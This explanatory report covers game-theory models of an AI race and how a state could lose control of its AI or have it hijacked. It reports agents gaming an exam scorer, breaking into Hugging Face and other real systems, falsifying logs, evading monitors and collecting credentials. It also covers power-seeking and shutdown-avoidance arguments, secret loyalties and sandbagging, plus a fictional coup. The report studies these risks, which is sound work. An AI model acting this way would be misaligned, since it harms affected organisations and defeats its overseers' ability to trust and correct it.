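*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", its name for a game in which both sides prefer mutual restraint but each fears betrayal. The earlier example of two states that start racing because of a false rumour was also a trust dilemma. The paper's argument starts from the assumptions of people who want to race. If the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, each of the ways a state can lose its project would become more dangerous. Rivals would have a stronger reason to attack the project. An escaped AI could, by assumption, defeat the armed forces of a great power.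 So large a lead would also require progress too fast for work on control to keep up. The few people in charge of the AI would gain the same advantage over their fellow citizens, which could end democracy in the winning country.

A larger prize makes racing more attractive, but it also increases these dangers, which undermines the case for racing. A state that understood this would want to race only if it expected other states to.

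Katzke and Futerman illustrate the game with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for a mutual race. Their table gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to a state that races alone. This contradicts their text, so the two numbers are probably the wrong way round. With them swapped, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be at least 50%. They think an agreement could survive imperfect verification because a higher payoff from mutual restraint lowers the confidence each state needs.

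They also show how a state that fears its rival could race anyway. Suppose the United States thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as a loss of control. It will then choose the 10% risk, even though a loss of control would endanger all of humanity.

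Their argument works well against anyone who says that superintelligence would be all-powerful and that their own country should hurry to build it, but it is less convincing as a prediction. A leader who expected to command the AI personally might see the concentration of power as a benefit. And if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, a state would gain less by winning the race, but its rivals would also have less reason to attack the project.

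### Would a worse catastrophe restrain anyone?

If losing control of an AI would be harmful enough, the RAND model changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a game in which cooperation is stable. Tan reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion by assuming that the race is already under way and the only question is who deploys first.

Let V be the value of a working AGI, I the cost of building it, D the cost of a global catastrophe, and π the chance that the AI is safe. S is the follower's share of the benefits. The payoffs are:

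- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, because an escaped AI harms the follower as much as the leader. The term cancels out when the state compares the two options, so D does not affect the choice.

Suppose π is 0.85, S is 0, I is 1 and D is 20. If V is 3, the leader expects to lose 1.45 and the follower expects to lose 3. Each state would rather deploy the AI than let its rival do so, although both would be better off if neither did. This happens when V is between about 1.2 and 4.7, a range Tan calls the "suicide region". If D rises to 100, the top of the range rises to about 19 and the bottom stays the same. A worse catastrophe therefore makes deployment irrational in more cases without making it less likely.

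Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that does not launch its missiles normally survives, so the horror of nuclear war is a reason to wait. Waiting to deploy AGI does not offer the same safety, because a rival's AGI can still destroy the state.

The result depends on the follower's payoff, which is calculated as if the rival deploys anyway, at the same level of risk. If both states might wait, deploying should instead be compared with a world in which nobody has deployed yet, and D matters again. RAND's model gives the same answer because, once the rival has accelerated, both countries incur c whether or not the second one accelerates too. Accelerating is then the best reply however large c is. The two models differ less in states' incentives than in whether there is still time for both to hold back.

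Tan also considers a state that thinks it is more careful than its rival. Such a state has an extra reason to be first, worth D × (its own π − the rival's π). With D at 20 and safety levels of 0.85 and 0.75, this "saviour premium" is 2, which is more than the AI costs to build. The state would therefore deploy an AI that was worth nothing to it to stop its rival from deploying a less safe one. The premium grows with D, so the people most afraid of a catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry. If each state believes it is the more careful one, both speed up, even though at least one of them is wrong.

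### When a pause serves a state's own interest

The fullest attempt to find out when rivals would choose to stop is a preprint, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their model has two states, and each either races or pauses. It uses these variables:

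- Δ is the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard.
- W is the winner's advantage. At 0 the loser does as well as the winner, and at 1 the winner takes everything.
- C is the cost of uncontrolled AI, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. It can be larger than 1, so a catastrophe can be much worse than losing the race.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the more luck decides who wins.
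- s is the safety level. A state that pauses has s = 1, and a state that races has s = 0.85, a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins.

State i's expected payoff, when its rival is j, is

P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C].

The first half covers the case in which state i wins. State i gets 1 if its AI is safe and loses C if it isn't. The second half covers the case in which the rival wins. State i then gets 1 − W if the rival's AI is safe and loses C if it isn't.

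If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s) ÷ σ. With s at 0.85 and σ at 0.2, B is 0.75 and the odds roughly double. If the two states are level, racing while the other pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 68%.

Each state has two thresholds, which makes four in all. Let Q be the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. A state pauses in response to a pause if

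C ≥ (W ÷ (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1,

and it pauses even if its rival races if

C ≥ (sW ÷ (1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1.

Take W = 1, so that the winner takes everything, and two equal states, so that Q = 0.5. The first threshold is (1 ÷ 0.15) × 0.528 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.76. The second is (0.85 ÷ 0.15) × 1.117 × 0.5 − 1 = 2.16. Changing the assumptions moves both:

| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
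|---|---|---|
| Equal to its rival | C at least 0.76 | C at least 2.16 |
| Frontrunner, gap of 0.4 | Always | Always |
| Laggard, gap of 0.4 | C at least 2.10 | C at least 4.58 |
| Equal, but W = 0.7 | C at least 0.23 | C at least 1.22 |
| Equal, but σ = 0.1 | C at least 1.59 | C at least 8.86 |

A state can more easily show restraint when the prize for winning the race is smaller. Restraint is harder when the outcome depends less on luck, because cutting safety then gives the state a more reliable lead, as in Emery-Xu et al.'s model.

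Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds". In Preemption, racing is the only stable outcome, and equal states are in this world if C is below 0.76. In Trust, which covers values of C from 0.76 to 2.16, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

At C = 1.5, two equal states are in the Trust world. The payoffs to one of them are:

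| | Its rival pauses | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| It races | 0.42 | 0.20 |

Each state prefers to do what the other does, and both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. A state should pause if it thinks there is at least a 30% chance that its rival will. If C were only 1, it would need to be about 70% sure that its rival would pause. The more a state fears the AI, the less confident it needs to be that its rival will pause.

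If one state has a lead of 0.4 and C is still 1.5, the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning when both pause, and it would rather protect that chance than gamble. The laggard races because doing so raises its chance from 12% to 22%. The world is safer than if both raced, because the laggard usually loses, but there is no moratorium. If C were above 2.10, the laggard would pause as well. Its other threshold, 4.58, would matter only if the frontrunner raced, which it never does here. A frontrunner might also persuade the laggard to pause by offering something in return. *The IAEA Solution* studies a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that gives up the dangerous technology, and finds that the pact's success depends on the size of the gap.

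The formula overstates how willing a state that is far behind would be to race, because it leaves out the cost of racing. Under the formula, if C is below about 2.5, a state races against a frontrunner that pauses, no matter how far behind it is. In reality, a state such as North Korea would first have to pay for the chips.

Roussel and his co-authors argue that people's estimates of C are rising. They cite open letters from researchers, polls in which around 60% of Americans expressed concern about AI or support for a pause, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI summit in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence that worry has spread, but weaker evidence about the people who would decide, since Trump has dismissed such warnings as a conspiracy and Xi has combined his own warnings with support for faster development.

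### How far to trust the thresholds

The thresholds depend on what "pause" means in this model. A state that pauses can still win, so pausing here is closer to careful development than to a moratorium. Two equal states that both pause each have a 50% chance of building a safe superintelligence, and a state that pauses while its rival races still wins 32% of the time.

Suppose instead that a state that pauses really stops, and that a world without superintelligence is worth 0.5 to each state. A state that broke the agreement would face no competition and would expect a payoff of 0.85 − 0.15C, so equal states would keep to the pause only if C were at least 2.33, three times the original threshold. If the rival were already racing, stopping would no longer reduce the chance of catastrophe. C would then cancel out, as it does in Tan's model, and a state would not stop alone, however bad the catastrophe.

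The model also sets the risk from a paused project at zero. If careful development still had a 10% chance of catastrophe, compared with 15% for a race, the threshold for equal states to cooperate would rise from 0.76 to about 3.75. States have much less reason to slow down if they doubt that it would make development much safer.

The 15% figure is an assumption too. Roussel and his co-authors base it on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Those answers concern the danger of advanced AI in general, not how much of it comes from racing. The formulas also use this number to set how much speed a state gains by racing, so a less dangerous race is a slower one. But a government might well believe that skipping tests would save a lot of time and add only a 1% risk. If it gained as much speed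 as in the original example, it would agree to a pause only if C were above 25.

Restraint would probably be harder with more than two states. In Armstrong's table, going from two teams to five raised the risk from zero to 60%, even when no team had any information. An agreement between the United States and China would also have to hold if a third competitor joined the race.

In most of these models, each state decides only once, but real states would keep revising their decisions. RAND has a version with repeated rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Cooperation can last if both countries earn more before AGI arrives when both go slowly than when both rush, and if each threatens to speed up permanently once the other does. Cooperation is easiest to sustain while AGI seems far away. As AGI gets closer, there are fewer future rewards to lose and coming first matters more, so a deal may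 be hardest to keep at the point when governments become convinced they need one.

A race can continue after one state wins, because the loser might go on to build its own, less safe AI. Emery-Xu and his co-authors find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more, because each state then bears less of the responsibility for its own safety level. RAND acknowledges that rushing could also backfire if it caused an accident and the public turned against the project.

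States may also disagree about C. If one of two equal states puts it at 3 and the other at 0.5, the first will pause and the second will race, whatever the other does. To change this, the more worried state would have to persuade its rival that the danger is real. Proving that it is trustworthy wouldn't work, because the rival isn't afraid of being betrayed.

Finally, every model here treats a government as one rational person. Roussel and his co-authors note that an American president, who faces an election every four years, may care more about winning the next one than about a slow-moving danger. RAND assumes that countries can direct their companies, but a president who wanted to pause would first have to make the companies stop.

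## How could a state lose control of the AI it builds?

The models of racing reduce the danger to one number, the chance that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe. Part of that danger is that, even without a traitor or an enemy, engineers doing their best to build an AI that follows a government's orders could end up with one that nobody can reliably direct, correct or stop. A United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control in almost the same way in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

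A state could lose control of its AI through a series of small failures. The engineers train the AI on an imperfect measure of what they want, and their tests don't reveal what it has learned. As they let it do more of the research and checking, it shapes its own successors, and eventually people can no longer judge the work.

### Training rewards what developers can measure

In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a model so that it does more of whatever earned a high score. The score is a measurable proxy for what they want. If an AI earns points when its code passes a set of tests, it can earn them by writing good code or by tampering with the tests. Rendall and colleagues note that capable systems often find unintended ways to score well, and that an AI could understand what its developers meant and still pursue the target they gave it.

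The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented example. OpenAI was giving its agents a hard hacking exam in which each had to break into a particular piece of software. METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, largely about ways to cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the exam's automatic scorer worked. Most agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that none of this improved their scores.

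Nobody had told the agents to attack a company. But OpenAI found that during one training run that contributed to the main model, agents had probed off-limits systems more and more often, and training had reinforced this behavior. The exam made things worse because it had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. An agent rewarded only for success has no acceptable way to finish an impossible task.

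Governments set impossible tasks too. Suppose a defence ministry rewarded its AI for plans to find every enemy submarine, but no such plan could work. The AI might learn to write plans that convinced the ministry.

### A good test result does not reveal the motive

Training changes how an AI behaves without showing why it behaves that way. For example, one model might have the goal of following instructions, while another has the goal of getting high scores and follows instructions because its trainers are watching. The two would behave identically throughout training, and would behave differently only once the second could get high scores by other means.

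If both models always pass a safety test, a pass is no evidence of which one has been built. Engineers who thought there was a 20% chance that they had built the second kind should still put it at 20% after a perfect result. Rendall and colleagues add that the most advanced models can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes adapt their behaviour. A ministry that demanded a clean test report before deployment could get one without learning much about whether the model was safe.

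AI systems can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that all three models mistook the real systems for part of a simulation. According to Hindustan Times, one downloaded user data and deleted records at a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's. Armed forces constantly run exercises, so a military AI would spend much of its time in them, and the consequences could be far more serious if it mistook a real operation for an exercise.

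### When AI builds and checks its successor

Human researchers can find such faults if they have the time and can follow the work, but self-improvement makes both less likely. Anthropic's staff were already struggling to review all the code Claude wrote, and a project working much faster would produce far more than people could read.

People therefore tend to hand the checking to AI as well. This happened even in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to review. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

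The records may also be unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of what they did. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) describes the falsifications as small, easily noticed trials, and says that agents were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. A reviewer who relied on the same logs would still have to consider that an agent might have altered them.

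When an AI helps to build its successor, it may write the training code, invent the practice problems and grade the answers. If it grades cheating too leniently, its successor learns to cheat a little more, and may then grade even more leniently. This could happen by accident. A model with goals of its own could also deliberately train its successor to share them.

Even a small risk adds up over many generations of models. Suppose each new model has a 2% chance of acquiring a serious fault that gets past the checks and into every later model. After ten generations, the chance that the current model has such a fault is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. After fifty, it is about 64%. These figures are too high if better tests later uncover old faults, and too low if each generation is harder to check than the one before.

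Trying to fix one fault can also create another. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI thought the behaviour might have come from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions, but was not sure.

But AI might also make checking much better. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it had not switched them on for the hacking exam. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A state could require monitors like these on everything its project ran. They would help less if a more capable model learned to reason in ways the monitors could not follow, or if the monitoring AI shared the faults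 of the AI it monitored.

Mathematicians can sometimes check a proof they could not have found themselves, but there is no equivalent way to check that a new kind of AI will stay obedient in situations it has never encountered. Once people can no longer understand the AI's design either, they have to rely on its past behavior and on other AIs' assessments of it.

### Would an AI resist correction?

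Most faulty software is only a nuisance because its owners can turn it off. People who fear a permanent loss of control usually argue that a sufficiently capable AI would try to prevent its owners from turning it off. Whatever its goal, an AI could probably achieve it more easily with more money, computing power and information, and couldn't achieve it if someone switched it off. An AI whose only goal was to cure a disease would therefore have a reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

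This argument doesn't require the AI to be conscious or to hate anyone. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking, who compared such an AI to people who flood an anthill when they build a hydroelectric dam, without any malice towards the ants. A superintelligence might copy itself to other computers, persuade its keepers to leave it running, or steal secrets to use as leverage.

An AI could also exploit rivalry between states. Lukas Gloor, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, suggested in 2016 that an AI could send its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments, ideally ones with little to lose. North Korea would fit, though it would still need chips to run the AI. A government about to shut down a disobedient system would have to worry that a rival might run a copy.

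The argument that an AI would seek power has a gap, because an AI could find power useful and still have little use for more of it. A system whose goal is to finish a report by Friday, within the rules, gains almost nothing by seizing a power station. The argument applies best to an AI with an open-ended, long-term goal. A state in a race might well give its AI a goal of that kind, such as "keep us ahead of our rivals".

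Some writers hope that a superintelligence would work out what is right and do it. Rendall and colleagues reply that philosophers disagree about whether intelligence leads to moral insight, and that an AI with such insight might not care. They also cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large threat to human survival or that it poses none.

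The agents' behaviour in July gives each side some support. According to OpenAI, some of them stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This looks like resource-seeking on a small scale. But Greenblatt reports that other agents deliberately ended their own runs to get information for the rest, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive. A few refused to take part because they thought the attack was wrong. The agents seem to have wanted to pass an exam, and to have valued power only as far as it helped them pass.

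### Sudden loss and gradual dependence

A state might lose control in a few hours if an AI that had behaved well found a way out of its data centre and spread to other computers before anyone noticed. Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a more capable swarm with similar faults to the one in July could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months (IBTimes UK, *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*). Amodei knows what the newest models can do, but this is a personal forecast, and he made it while arguing for slower development.

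A state could also lose control gradually, over years, without the AI ever escaping. Suppose a government first uses AI to choose experiments, then to analyse intelligence, and then to plan military supplies and advise on what its rival will do next. Each change saves time and works well. The officials who used to do these jobs retire, and nobody trains replacements. The government still has the legal power to turn the AI off, but doing so would now halt its research and intelligence analysis and let its rival take the lead.

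Competition encourages this kind of dependence even if the AI does what its owners ask. Rendall and colleagues draw on a school of international relations theory which holds that states seek power because they would otherwise lose out to rivals that do. States will want AIs that add to their influence, and the systems best at this will spread. Success could also make governments careless. Rendall and colleagues think this has happened with nuclear weapons, since decades without a nuclear war have led states to act as if deterrence can never fail.

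The July intrusion had elements of both. The attack on Hugging Face took only a few days, but agents had left their first unauthorised message on 12 May. An OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise how much it mattered, so they fixed the immediate problem and restarted the exams. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several warnings the company failed to act on.

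### What a race adds

These failures could happen in a project with no rivals, but a state that is racing has less time to find them. Suppose a thorough safety test takes six weeks, and a laboratory delays its research until the result is in. If AI has made that research five times faster, the laboratory loses as much progress as it would once have made in thirty weeks. As AI speeds up research, waiting for tests therefore uses up more of a state's lead, unless testing speeds up too.

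Secrecy also reduces the number of people who might notice a problem. If each reviewer has an independent 20% chance of spotting a particular flaw, ten reviewers together have an 89% chance of catching it, while three have a 49% chance. Real reviewers tend to share blind spots, so adding more helps less than in this example, particularly if they all work for the same ministry.

Anthropic's own incidents show how one company's openness can help another discover its own problems. The earliest took place in April, but Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), did not know about any of them for months. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. In response, Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July and had identified all three intrusions by the next day. The review eventually covered more than 141,000 runs, according to Fortune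 (2026). If OpenAI had been a secret government project, Anthropic would not have had this reason to look.

A race would also make it harder for rivals to share safety research. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. Both countries were safer if neither side's weapons could go off without orders. Similarly, no state benefits when its rival loses control of a powerful AI. But a technique for making AI more obedient might also make it a better researcher or weapon, so officials in a race would be tempted to keep the technique secret.

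Those officials might also understand the danger and accept it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the danger of losing control was a reason to race, because a country with a comfortable lead could give up part of it to work on safety. But its leaders would have to do so just when AI was improving fastest and the lead therefore seemed most valuable.

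### From a company to a state

A state project could be safer or more dangerous than the company projects involved in the 2026 incidents. OpenAI was running the exam with reduced safeguards. When it later tested a model with the instructions and software that its customers use, the model's tendency to break into other systems during the exam fell by more than a factor of 100. This suggests that ordinary safeguards work quite well. But a state that wanted an AI to break into other people's computers would have to remove some of them.

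A military laboratory might isolate its computers better than OpenAI did, since governments have long kept secrets on machines with no internet connection. Better isolation would make an escape less likely, but it would not stop an AI from giving its owners bad advice or training a faulty successor.

It is also unclear who would notice a loss of control first. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, when the agents already had administrator access to one of its research clusters, and linked it to the attack the next day. The AI researcher Stuart Russell says OpenAI lost control of a large part of its computing infrastructure. If so, the loss was temporary, because the company could still stop the agents once it knew about them. If a foreign government found a state's AI in its networks,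 it might assume that the intrusion was deliberate, and the state might not know enough to deny it.

Companies also face some outside scrutiny, including lawsuits that few governments would allow over a classified weapon. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research study the July attack, but it could remove non-public information from their report, and their study did not cover its safeguards or planned repairs. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to examine the origins of such behaviour and the likely effect of the repairs. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that it knew its safeguards were inadequate and had admitted to at least 80 cases of agents exceeding their limits. OpenAI rejects the allegations as presented, according to *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* on the Czech news site Centrum.cz.

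### Would a government stop?

The companies eventually stopped some of their work, despite intense competition. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model that led the attack, a model it had never planned to release. It also paused reinforcement learning on models it intended to release and delayed its largest planned training run. It moved resources to safety as well, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributes the slowdown to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic suspended its hacking exams and temporarily halted some training, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

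In September another OpenAI research model got limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents look for ways out, and fixed the weaknesses they found.

These pauses are evidence that competitors sometimes slow down. But the September pause lasted only 11 days, and the company could see what it needed to fix. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

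A government could halt AI development more thoroughly than a company could, because it could order every AI laboratory in the country to stop at once. It would not need to reassure investors or replace lost revenue. But it could not order a foreign rival to stop, and the officials who called a halt would take the blame if that rival pulled ahead. Fewer outsiders could also embarrass the government into stopping a secret project.

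A government in a race would therefore probably stop for at least a few weeks after an obvious accident with an obvious remedy. It would be much less likely to stop for months because one team suspected the latest model had hidden goals. OpenAI's record suggests this too, since it paused after a public attack on another firm but not after its own staff saw the early signs in May. A fault that passes unnoticed from one generation of AI to the next might not cause an obvious accident until it was too late to correct.

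### How likely do experts think it is?

Experts disagree widely about the risk. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That is not a prediction that it would escape human control, and the survey predates the incidents of 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

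James Fearon is more sceptical, and asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence whose abilities we cannot imagine. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat may be hard to imagine without being unlikely. People had no idea what viruses were before modern medicine, yet biological weapons turned out to be a real danger. This is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't help to estimate its probability.

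The record of incidents doesn't settle the question either. Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. It uses a broad definition, and the figure could rise just because more people are using agents or reporting the agents' mistakes. But Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that our ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do. If so, the count could be missing many incidents. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators of the July attack called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one we will get.

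A government deciding whether to race needs an estimate of how much safer its project would be if it went more slowly. Neither the survey nor Hubinger's figure provides one. A slower, more open project could avoid much of the danger if most of it comes from haste and secrecy. But if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence at any speed, even a careful state could lose control.

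## How could a few people turn the project to their own ends?

A state can lose control of its project even if the AI follows orders, because the wrong people may be giving them. A group that changes or bypasses the AI's directive for its own benefit has hijacked the AI.

Officials have always been able to abuse the institutions they run, but only with other people's help. A general who wants to overthrow the government has to persuade soldiers to follow him, and any of them might refuse or warn someone. An AI that did the soldiers' work would remove this difficulty. Using AI in place of engineers would also remove people who might notice somebody tampering with the AI.

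### Who controls the directive

To control a directive, somebody has to write it, train the AI to follow it, and check the result. Employees of AI companies currently do most of this. They write a document, often called a model spec, that describes how a model should behave. Engineers turn the spec into training data and scoring rules, and testers look for behaviour that breaks it. A government that buys the model can negotiate terms and run its own tests, but it usually sees only the finished product.

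Whoever trains a model has more power over it than whoever writes the published rules for its behavior. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that a tiny amount of further training can undo the safety training of current models. An engineer with access to the weights could therefore change whom the model obeys without changing the published rules.

A directive can also be narrow from the start. A dictator could order an AI that obeys only him, and his engineers could build it. The project would be doing what the state ordered, so nobody would have hijacked it, and an auditor comparing the AI's behaviour with its instructions would find nothing wrong. But the population would have no say in what the AI did.

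Officials could openly take over a project that began with broader rules. A president might demand that government AI put his orders ahead of its other duties, and succeed despite protests. Because the takeover would be public, courts, legislators and staff would have a chance to resist.

Insiders could instead give the AI a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its official users. The government would keep relying on the AI without knowing about this loyalty.

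A foreign state could try to plant the same kind of loyalty, through an agent on the staff or by breaking into the computers used for training. This could be more useful to the state than stealing the weights, because its rival would pay to run the compromised AI and would trust the AI's advice. Even a rumour of tampering might make a government afraid to use its own system if it could not rule the tampering out. Countries that buy AI from the United States or China already have this worry, because the supplier's government might have tampered with it.

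### An early statement of the problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the dangers of superintelligence, raised this problem in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He asked what goal a superintelligence should have, and told its builders to "avoid hijacking the destiny of humankind". He thought programmers were ordinary people who did not deserve a larger vote than anyone else just because they wrote the code.

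He proposed that the AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act only where these improved wishes largely agreed. He proposed this partly to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's initial goals. Others have a strong reason to stop the builders or finish first if a superintelligence would impose its builders' wishes on everyone. Finishing first matters much less if the AI would give everyone's wishes equal weight, whoever built it.

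Yudkowsky tested the idea by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who were skilled and cautious enough to build such an AI. Neither side could expect the other to accept the advice "use my values". The best advice each could give the other was to include everybody and allow for its own mistakes. He concluded that he should follow this advice himself.

Nobody knows how to work out what an improved humanity would want. Yudkowsky called part of the essay obsolete before he published it, and he accepted that the programmers' choice of starting point would still have enormous effects. He also worried more about well-meaning researchers making a technical mistake than about terrorists, because the researchers would probably build the AI first.

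The proposal does not suit a national project well. A government that pays for superintelligence to get ahead of its rivals would gain little from an AI that cared equally about the rivals' citizens. Even if the government built such an AI, its rivals could not easily confirm this.

### What would make a coup easier

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the narrower danger that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The report considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and identifies three things that would make a coup easier.

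AI that is loyal to a leader could replace the soldiers, civil servants and workers on whom even dictators now depend. That loyalty might arise without a plot. In one of Forethought's examples, the armed forces train robot soldiers to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first when the two conflict. In another, a company trains an AI engineer to follow any legal instruction, because managers think further ethical limits would slow it down. If no law clearly forbade it, that AI might later follow an instruction to build a hidden loyalty into the next model.

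Secret loyalty would help a plotter whose overseers would block an AI workforce that was openly loyal to the plotter. In April 2025, Forethought judged that deception trained into current models was basic and easy to discover. But a year later, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that developers can build narrow secret loyalties into models and that black-box audits mostly miss them. Checks of the training data can find them.

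A few people could also keep the most capable AI for themselves. Only the richest projects can afford to build it, and they already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Once AI speeds up research, the same delay could put insiders far ahead of the public. Within a project, the chief executive or a senior official might cite security or productivity to demand unrestricted access, while everyone else lost theirs.

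Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run 1 billion to 10 billion copies of an AI that used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 billion to 50 billion people. The assumption about efficiency may be far too generous, but even if the low estimate were a thousand times too high, one person could still command the equivalent of five million experts.

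Each of these advantages makes the others easier to get. A president with exclusive access to the best AI could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army. A chief executive with loyal AI engineers could order them to build secret loyalties into models. Those models could then give bad advice to their master's opponents and deliberately do badly on tests so that outsiders would underestimate them.

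### From one leader to an army

Forethought shows how these steps might fit together in a fictional scenario. In 2030 the US government merges the country's leading AI work into a single "Project Prometheus" and puts Dr Nathan Reeves in charge. After the project develops an AI that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him.

He can do this only because the AI can do the research. If he needs human engineers, one of them might report him. Suppose inserting a secret loyalty takes twenty engineers, each with an independent 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that none of them does is only 12%. With two engineers, it rises to 81%, and if AI does all the work, nobody else has to know.

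Reeves then starts to fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology. He takes the advice of an AI that only he can consult and orders his workforce to make every future system secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next, so he only has to give the order once. Self-improvement also makes the loyalty harder to find, because the project's AI pulls further ahead of anything outside auditors can use to examine it.

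More generations could also work against him, because each new model gives auditors another chance to find the loyalty. If they had an independent 10% chance of finding it in each generation, they would have a 65% chance of finding it within ten. In practice the chances would not be independent, since a method that failed on one model might well fail on its successor. If a new model appeared every few weeks, the auditors might also not finish testing one before the project replaced it.

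Finally, the loyalty spreads to military systems. AI research produces new weapons so quickly that the military feels it must buy them or fall behind, and Project Prometheus is the only supplier. The military tests its drones, tanks and communication networks carefully, but the AI that designed them was disloyal long before the military became involved, and it can put great effort into passing the tests. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

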